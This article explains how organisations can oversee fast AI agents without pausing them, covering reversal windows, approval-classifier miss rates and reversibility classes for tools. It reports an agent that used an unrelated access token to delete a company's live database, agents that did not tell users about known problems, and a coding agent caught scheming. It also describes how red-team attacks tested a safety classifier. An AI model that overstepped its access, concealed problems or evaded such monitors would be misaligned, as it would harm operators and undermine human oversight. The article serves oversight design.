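# Overseeing Fast AI Agents Without Pausing Them

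## What it means to oversee an agent without stopping it

In asynchronous oversight, people inspect, correct or reverse an AI agent's actions while it keeps working. Synchronous approval instead makes the agent stop before an action and wait for a person to allow it. The choice matters more as agents get faster, because a person who must approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the work. An organisation that accepts this delay may fall behind one that does not.

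An agent here is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software as tools. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) limits the term to systems whose steps have observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message, which excludes chatbots that only produce text. Most agents run in a loop in which the model reasons about the task, requests an action, reads the result (an error message, say) and reasons again. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that this work can go on for hours without a break.

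Each action an agent requests is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, for example to read a log, run a command or refund an order, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a copy of the project's files, where a bad command damages nothing that anyone relies on. But an agent is of limited use if it never changes anything outside its sandbox, so sooner or later it will make a payment, send a message or delete a record from a live database. Such changes are called external effects.

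Oversight gets hard when an agent's actions affect the outside world. Zhai and colleagues separate what the agent has read and reasoned, which a developer can always roll back to an earlier point, from what it has done to the world. Only some changes to the world can be exactly reversed. For example, an email that has reached its reader can't be recalled, however well the model plans.

### Approving each step, or correcting the work as it runs

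The advantage of synchronous approval is that nothing happens until someone has agreed to it. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, supports it with an interrupt function that pauses the agent until a person responds. These pauses slow the agent, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that the quality of review can also fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. The organisation then accepts the delay without getting the careful judgement it wanted.

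With asynchronous oversight, a correction reaches the agent in the middle of its task. Some coding assistants already let users steer a running request. Zhai and colleagues tested how much work has to be wasted when a user makes such a correction. Their procedure finds the earliest hard-to-undo step that conflicts with the user's new wishes, undoes the work from there on and has the agent replan the rest. They compared it with a full restart in 1,008 runs in which the model DeepSeek-V3 did jobs such as planning an event or arranging travel. The procedure produced results about as good as the restart's and wasted roughly one-fifteenth as many steps. However, the simulated tools in these runs came with labels for how reversible they were, and an operator of real tools has to work those labels out first.

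Four mechanisms provide most of the protection that makes it reasonable to let an agent run on:

- Shadow execution means running the agent on real inputs while its outputs change nothing outside a test copy. Staff can compare what it would have done with what they did themselves. A canary release often comes next: the new version gets a small share of real work, and the share widens only if it behaves.
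- Delayed commit holds an action's effects in a staging area until a check passes or a waiting period ends. If a mistake gets through anyway, people turn to rollback, which restores the state that existed before the action. Where exact restoration is impossible they need compensation, a further action that makes up for the effect, such as a refund.
- An action budget is an allowance of actions, or of unrecoverable loss, that agents may spend before a person must renew it. It limits the damage even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.
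- A review queue is the list of actions waiting for a person to inspect them, before or after they take effect. Its order matters, since a reviewer who reaches an entry too late can only record what happened.

### The timing condition

"Too late" has a fairly exact meaning. For a person to be able to change the outcome of an action, the following has to hold:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < reversal window

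The time to detect, or detection lag, runs from the harmful action until someone or something notices it. The reversal window is the time during which someone can still cancel or undo the action without too much expense or disruption. Both start when the action happens, so a slower alarm leaves less time to respond. Detecting and reversing harmful actions in time is only part of meaningful human control, which also requires that people understand what the agent does and that someone is accountable for it.

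Before AI agents existed, the security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this arithmetic as P > D + R, meaning that a system is secure if its protection (P) lasts longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) combined. In his example, thieves break into a jewellery shop through a window that shatters at the first blow, so its protection time is zero. If the alarm takes one second to register the break and the police take two minutes to arrive, the thieves have 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls the exposure, and the owner needs to know how much they can carry off in that time. For agents, reaction splits into deciding and acting, because working out whether an action was wrong can take longer than reversing it, and may fall to a different person. A period that starts once the agent has acted also replaces the protection time, which measures how long a barrier holds before the harm.

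It is easy to underestimate how long detection takes. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) reports timings from a public database of security incidents. Among 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time, discovery took about 198 days on average and 10 hours at the shortest. Only four records allowed a comparison between the time of discovery and the first theft of data, and in all four the theft began before anyone discovered the intrusion. Those intruders were hiding, whereas an agent whose every call is logged should be easier to watch, so the figures are a poor guide to how long detection takes with agents. They do suggest measuring detection time before relying on detection.

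An incident from April 2026 includes one case that fails the condition and one that meets it. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. A coding agent (the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The founder alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

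At the time, Railway offered two ways to make the same deletion, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A deletion through Railway's web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. A deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately and had no undo. The condition holds easily for the dashboard, since ten minutes to detect the deletion and even an hour to decide and act total far less than 48 hours. The agent's route left no time to reverse the deletion, so no reaction could have been fast enough.

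Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive connecting with Crane, using backups that had appeared unavailable on the customer's screen after the deletion. The agent's route still fails the test, because Crane could not have reversed the deletion himself, and more than 30 hours later he did not know whether recovery was possible. Railway has since extended the same 48 hours to deletions through the programming interface, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May.

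Even 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. The window can also close well before the provider's deadline, because the definition includes acceptable cost. When PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, the useful window for the rental firms was one night, because customers were at the counter on Saturday morning and the firms had no record of who they were.

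When the condition fails, either people must get faster or the window must get longer. Lengthening the window seems more promising where the agent works in seconds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a similar view of a coding agent caught scheming, that is, covertly working against its operators. Shutting the agent down takes time, and meanwhile its code can enter the shared code base and reach a product. The paper therefore proposes holding all of the agent's code until it has passed a review. The agent can keep working during that review. For problems that surface later, the paper adds a quarantine in which staff trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, pull it from every build and check it again.

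### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A retail company runs an operations agent that looks after its servers, customer accounts and order records. The agent makes 600 tool calls an hour, or one every six seconds. Of these, 480 have no external effect because the agent is only reading something or working inside its sandbox. The other 120 fall into groups according to what the company could do about a mistake.

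| Kind of call | Calls per hour | On average, one every | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external effect | 480 | 7.5 seconds | Reading a server log |
| Restorable | 90 | 40 seconds | Changing a setting whose old value the company has saved |
| Compensable | 24 | 2.5 minutes | Ordering extra server capacity that carries a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | 6 | 10 minutes | Emailing a customer |

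Putting a call in the right row takes some care. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) stress in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone.

Schwartau estimates that responding to a problem on a computer network takes 9 minutes and 10 seconds: ten seconds to detect it, two minutes to notify an administrator, five for the administrator to get somewhere they can act, and two to fix it. At these rates, the invented agent makes about 92 calls in that time. About 18 have external effects, and on average nearly one is irreversible. If the first call was a mistake, the later ones may build on it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse while trying to fix it.

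What the company can undo differs from row to row. It can reverse a wrong setting as long as the saved value is there and nobody has changed the setting again in the meantime. It can cancel the extra capacity at a price. It can't undo an email after it is sent, so a person can only change that outcome beforehand. Emails make up 6 of every 600 calls, so checking them takes much less of people's time than approving everything, but it still means checking 144 emails every 24 hours.

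### Where the idea came from

In agent research, the case for judging results after the fact goes back to Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*. They observed that people were checking a model's code and commands before running them, even though code is hard to understand. They argued that it is often much easier to see what an action did than to work out what it will do. They called this approach post-facto validation and proposed two protections to make it safe enough. The first is to undo actions that can be reversed, and the second is "damage confinement", which limits the harm from actions that can't. For example, a user might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to give it access to a bank account.

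GoEx, short for Gorilla Execution Engine, is software for undoing an agent's actions and limiting the damage they can do. For a call to a web service, it looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has none, it has a language model write one and then records whether the reversal worked. For databases, the model can write the reverse operation, which GoEx first tests on a small mock database, or GoEx can keep the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the change. Keeping the transaction open guarantees the undo but slows the system down. For files, GoEx uses the version-control program Git. It confines damage by restricting credentials. GoEx searches the user's request for the name of a service, so a request to send a Slack message unlocks only the Slack account.

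Patil and colleagues acknowledged that an undo written by a language model carries no guarantee, and that searching a request for a word is a coarse way to set permissions. They also acknowledged that a sent email can't be undone, so the only control is to decide beforehand whether the agent may send email at all. They conceded that results are sometimes the wrong thing to check. You learn more about a cake by tasting it than by reading its recipe, but with an audit report you might prefer to check the process. They supported their central claim, that results are easier to judge, with argument and examples, but did not run an experiment on how well people judge them. They warned that feedback may come after further work has been built on a mistake, but did not say how soon a person has to look, which the timing condition specifies.

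In 2026 several groups took on the harder problem of effects that can't be undone. They borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), an agent booking a holiday makes its reservations at once, but the software holds back the confirmation email until the whole booking is final. If the flight falls through, the software cancels the reservations, paying any hotel fee, and discards the email. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds back outside effects until the whole task has passed a check.

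Such systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and that rollback of external effects was rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the largest gap between the design it proposes and the software companies run today.

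## Deciding which pauses are worth their cost

A pause before an action is worth having if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs in delay and attention. Its value depends on three quantities:

value of a pause = chance the action is harmful × size of the loss × share of harmful actions the check catches

Loss here means whatever the organisation could not recover afterwards, so a pause before changing a setting that staff can restore in a minute would prevent little. An organisation can estimate the chance and size of a loss from its own incidents, but it is harder to know how often a person who sees a harmful action will stop it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured this in 2026 and found that people did so about one time in seven.

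### How often people catch a dangerous command

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

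The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, a language model that judges actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was studying its own product in an artificial setting. The testers had less reason to examine commands closely because none of their own code was at risk, so the human figure may be too low for people working on their own systems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the article doesn't give this classifier's false alarm rate in the experiment.

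Figures from ordinary use support this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Still, a plan gives the user something to compare with what they wanted, and a command often doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. Some reports fell into both groups.

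Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey relied on self-reports. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

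About 65% of the same developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. They most often stepped in themselves because the agent had misunderstood the task. Together with the rejected plans, these findings suggest pausing at the plan and at a few dangerous steps, and dropping most other pauses.

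### How the classifier works

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which the classifier replaces routine permission prompts. It became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, describe the order in which an action passes through it:

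1. The user's own rules come first. They can block an action, allow it or force a prompt. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python command, because the classifier would otherwise never see the commands most able to do damage.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project goes ahead unchecked, apart from writes to a few protected locations.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services. A fast first pass answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding.
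4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer route.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also strips out tool results, because an attacker can hide instructions in them. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them.

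After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. At launch, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that point because there was no user to ask. Under the current rules, the agent skips the blocked action and continues.

Most actions that the classifier allows therefore happen without a person seeing them first. If one of them is harmful, a person can change the outcome only afterwards, while the reversal window is open.

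### What the classifier lets through

How much the classifier misses depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions | 17% | 0.4%, in separate everyday traffic |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
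| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of the acceptable actions it checked |

As the first row shows, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second pass reduced that to 0.4%, but raised misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

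The 7% miss rate comes from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again on a set Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally attempt, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the classifier misses problems in everyday use.

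The ambiguous tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who wrote 128 server-administration requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. More than a third of the agent's changes were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. The test was deliberately hard and came four months before the August announcement, but vague requests are common in real work.

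Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

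These are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm if the safety systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users could also choose their mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

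Outside researchers found that auto mode had a smaller advantage over having no approval step. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% without an approval step. On a second set, where the harm was inside a tool that an innocent-looking command would run, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so these are not results for the product as Anthropic sells it.

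The second set exposes a weakness of any check that reads only the command. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the classifier hasn't read. The researchers' system first runs the command in a sandbox and shows an automated approver what changed. This system reduced harm to 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second, and wrongly blocked only 1% of the harmless counterparts in the second set.

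The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't work. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points to the 11% of commands that still got through and asks for more independent confirmation that the classifier resists hidden instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against its latest models only 0.09% of the time, so most of that resistance seems to come from the models.

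### The break-even sum

An organisation can use a catch rate to estimate the dollar value of a pause. Suppose a hypothetical action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss is $10. If people respond to a prompt as the testers did, the prompt prevents 13.6% of that loss and is worth $1.36. The classifier prevents 89% and is worth $8.90.

If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, $1.36 pays for 49 seconds of it. A prompt that takes ten seconds to answer seems worth it, unless it also breaks the developer's concentration. After 50 prompts, the catch rate is about 5% and the prompt is worth $0.50, so it is worth showing only if the developer can answer it and get back to what they were doing within 18 seconds.

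Each prompt also makes later ones less valuable. Early in a session, at a 17% catch rate, the same prompt would have been worth $1.70. If the 50 prompts in between caused the whole decline, each of them reduced the value of the next important one by 2.4 cents. Measures of delay don't include this loss from asking about trivial actions.

An extra prompt adds very little where the classifier is already running. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those 116. At six extra catches per 1,053 dangerous commands, the prompt is worth about $0.06, or two seconds of the developer's time. People and the classifier seem to miss many of the same commands, since the testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the classifier missed.

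The stakes can change the answer. The table keeps the risk at 1 in 1,000 and varies the loss.

| Possible loss | Prompt alone | Classifier alone | Prompt added to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.01 | $0.09 | Under $0.01 |
| $10,000 | $1.36 | $8.90 | $0.06 |
| $1,000,000 | $136 | $890 | $5.70 |

In the bottom row, even a habitual click on top of the classifier is worth $5.70. If a careful review caught half (another invented figure) of what the classifier misses, it would be worth about $55, enough to pay for half an hour of an engineer's time. This fits Anthropic's advice that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers also call auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approves every action carefully.

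The classifier also takes time and raises false alarms. Wu, Chen and colleagues timed their automated approver at a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. If a developer waited for it, that would cost about 9 cents, which cancels out the benefit in the $100 row. Usually nobody is waiting, and after a false alarm the agent typically needs only one more attempt.

This calculation is only as accurate as its catch rate. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, auto mode stopped 19% of unsafe actions, and at that rate the $8.90 falls to $1.90. An organisation would do better to measure its own catch rate by adding a few harmless fake commands to the prompts its agents show staff and counting how many the staff refuse.

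### What waiting costs

The calculation so far counts only the time a person spends deciding. The retail company's hypothetical operations agent makes 600 calls an hour. If each approval takes 20 seconds, approving every call would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of attention for each hour the agent runs. Approving only the 120 calls with external effects would take 40 minutes, and approving only the six irreversible ones would take two minutes.

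When nobody is at the keyboard, a pause lasts until somebody comes back. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests (sets of code changes ready for review). One permission prompt at 10:05 p.m. could have delayed all that work until morning.

Anthropic picked the customers in that article, but it also reports that, across its business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. This is a correlation, and developers who already hand a lot of work to agents have the most reason to turn auto mode on. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

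Software teams argued about approvals long before they used AI agents. *Accelerate* (2019), a report by the software delivery research programme DORA, surveyed how organisations approve changes to their systems. Respondents whose organisations required sign-off from a senior manager or an outside board were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

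Poor performance could also lead to heavy approval. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would link the two even if approvals did no harm. The result is better evidence that approval boards don't bring the expected safety than that they cause poor performance.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague during development, with automated tests to catch bad changes early and extra scrutiny for the risky ones. It warns against putting every change through the same process, because that leaves reviewers no time for the changes that need concentration. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often reduces stability.

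Share trading shows how much a short delay can matter when traders compete on speed. When news changes the value of a share, some offers on the exchange are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept them at the old price, while the firms that posted them race to cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these latency races from messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. They included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show who lost each race.

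Traders raced about once a minute over each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and a race most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), but Aquilina and colleagues put the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. A trader who waited for a person's approval would lose every race. Few agents work under such conditions. A customer may not notice a refund arriving five minutes late, so before giving up a pause, a firm should check whether coming second would mean losing the whole prize or just finishing five minutes later.

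### When everyone pauses together

A pause delays the firm's work and puts the firm behind rivals who don't wait. If everyone pauses, the work still finishes later, but the firm doesn't fall behind.

Suppose two online shops use agents to change their prices. Reviewing a change prevents $8.90 of expected loss and costs $2 in delay. If only one shop reviews its changes, it also loses $15 of sales to the other. The table shows what the first shop gains or loses on each change.

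| | Rival pauses | Rival doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pauses | Gains $6.90 | Loses $8.10 |
| Shop doesn't pause | Gains $15 | $0 |

Both shops do better if they both pause than if neither does. But each gains by skipping its own review, whatever the other does, so a voluntary agreement is unlikely to last and somebody has to enforce the pause. Stock exchanges can do that because every order on their market passes through them.

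Some exchanges use a speed bump, a tiny delay on incoming orders. At the American stock exchange IEX, it is 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader reaches them. Without those updates, delaying every order equally wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change who arrives first. Other speed bumps apply only to orders that would accept an existing offer. This gives the firm that posted the offer time to cancel, but the offer may then vanish just as an ordinary investor tries to take it.

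A batch auction removes the race more directly. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, then executes them together at a single price. Arriving first within the interval brings no advantage, so traders compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that end latency races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade quickly, by 17%. They based this estimate on races in a market that trades continuously, not on results from a market that had switched. Traders might also move to a rival exchange that still rewards speed.

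Market-wide circuit breakers stop everyone for much longer. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts share trading for 15 minutes. That gives people time to read the news and check whether their own systems have gone wrong, and nobody can trade ahead of them in the meantime. Economists worry most about a side effect called the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so help to trigger it. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. It had closed the market early on two of those days and may have hastened the selling.

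Firms that run agents don't seem to have an equivalent that binds competitors. Their agents' actions don't all pass through one exchange, and a firm that finds one tool too strict can switch to another or loosen its settings. Claude Code, for instance, keeps a check on deleting critical folders even in the mode that skips other permission prompts, but that check applies only to Claude Code users.

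The nearest thing is a delay that a provider builds into a service its customers share. Railway gives all its customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, whichever agents they use, so none falls behind another by accepting the delay. The agent doesn't have to wait either. Payment networks and code-hosting sites could do something similar, because rival firms' agents already have to use them.

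## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

To decide where an agent should wait, its operator needs to know which of the agent's mistakes people could repair afterwards. The operator therefore has to list every action the agent can take and judge whether each one could be undone. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme for making these judgements, which sorts actions into five classes and gives each class a default policy.

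| Class | What recovery would take | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Ask first, or spend from an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask every time |
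| Irreversible | No action would recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an action that the software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible. The classes are based on tools doing what the agent asked, so they don't cover a faulty tool that, say, loses a file while moving it.

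The policy for restorable actions works only if someone is told about them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that each had a hidden problem. In one, the agent was asked to cancel a passenger's flight, but the search showed one matching booking and reported a total of two. For 13 agents, the researchers then made the action reversible and supplied an undo tool. Agents that had been holding back acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. The test didn't include the newest models, but it still seems safer to have the software that carries out the action notify the user than to rely on the agent.

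### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The person or program responsible for the undo already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

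An action's class depends on who has the authority to undo it as well as on the action itself. When PocketOS's database was deleted, Railway's backups still held the earlier state, but only Railway could restore it, so the deletion was hard for PocketOS to recover from.

In their automated planning paper *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if further actions can undo all its effects. They call it uniformly reversible if the same further actions work whatever the state was beforehand. Creating a new file is uniformly reversible, because deleting the file always undoes it. Setting a server's memory limit to 8 gigabytes isn't, because undoing it depends on what the limit was before. Undoing many everyday changes also requires the old value, so the software has to save it first.

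*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system, also called CoAgent, that coordinates several agents working on the same live servers. The system builds this saving step into every tool that can have one. Each of these tools has a part that records what the undo will need, a part that makes the change and a part that reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. In a test with 71 server-fault tasks, CoAgent built 12 tools that change the system and found a workable reversal for each. It has no way to reverse an outside email or a payment, and it labels tools for those actions unrecoverable.

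CoAgent clears the saved copies once the agent's session is final, after which the change is no longer restorable. A restorable label therefore needs an expiry time, which limits how long the change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi found in experiments with files and databases that restoring the old state can also erase work someone else has done since.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because deleting it doesn't make readers forget it. An organisation that uses their scheme can lower the class of some other actions if it documents a reason, but it can't lower this one.

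Zhai and colleagues disagree. They use four classes and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate applications through the screen, treats a mistaken notification the same way.

A correction is enough for an email that gave the wrong delivery date, but not for one that contained another customer's home address. The operator can't know in advance which mistake the agent will make, so the stricter class seems right for a tool that can send any text to anyone. A tool that only puts a date into a fixed template could reasonably count as compensable.

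Waghmare and Sufi are less strict about notifications that merely accompany a change. If putting an order on hold automatically notifies the customer, they classify the action by the hold alone. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and its vagueness explains some of the disagreements over how to label particular tools.

An undo button can also mislead users into thinking that it will reverse everything. The interface in *Task-State Governance* shows users which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for.

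### Reversibility is not severity

Reversibility doesn't measure harm, since an irreversible action can be trivial and a reversible one can do serious damage before anyone undoes it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats the two separately. Anthropic had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, close to the 1% in the invented retail example.

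Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, even though a sent reminder can't be taken back. Retrieving patients' medical records and showing them to users averaged 4.4, even though looking up a record doesn't change it. Claude's scores are estimates, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or simulated.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead combines reversibility and consequence in one scale of 12 classes. It runs from reading data, through blocking a card and moving funds, to creating further agents. Blocking a card counts as partially reversible. A bank can unblock it quickly, but by then the customer may have been refused at a hotel desk. A single scale is simpler to administer, but staff can't tell from a high grade whether they need a backup, a spending limit or a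 second opinion.

Waghmare and Sufi intend their classes to supplement severity limits. On their own, the default policies would require a person to authorise every meeting reminder sent to an outsider. An operator who also scores severity could let those reminders go out without approval, but require it for a restorable change that would stop the checkout for an hour.

### How reliable the labels are

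Someone has to assign a class to each tool. Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Irreversible tools make up 21% of the registry, whereas 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. Different judges produced the two figures, but they could both be roughly right if agents mostly read and edit.

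MCP already has labels, called annotations. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, a developer can mark whether a tool is read-only, is destructive, is safe to call repeatedly and reaches outside its own environment. The standard treats an unmarked tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to reach outside its environment. But the annotations are only hints, and a dishonest server could mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files.

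Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes. They classed read-only tools as "no effect" and any other tool that interacts with outside systems as "irreversible". Of the remaining tools, they classed non-destructive ones as "restorable" and destructive ones as "hard to recover". For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare (24.5%), the class based on the hints differed from the one in their registry. It was stricter for 85 tools and looser for 33.

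For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. The hints would let it use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, including ten that the registry classes as irreversible and the hints mark as read-only. For the other 41, the hints would require approval and the registry would not. No tool could be classed as compensable from the hints, because they contain nothing about refunds, cancellation fees or other ways of making up for an effect.

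These comparisons don't establish which label is right, and the registry has problems of its own. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were looser. His review wasn't independent, because he is one of the registry's two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI.

The disagreements are concentrated in the middle of the scale:

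| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 |
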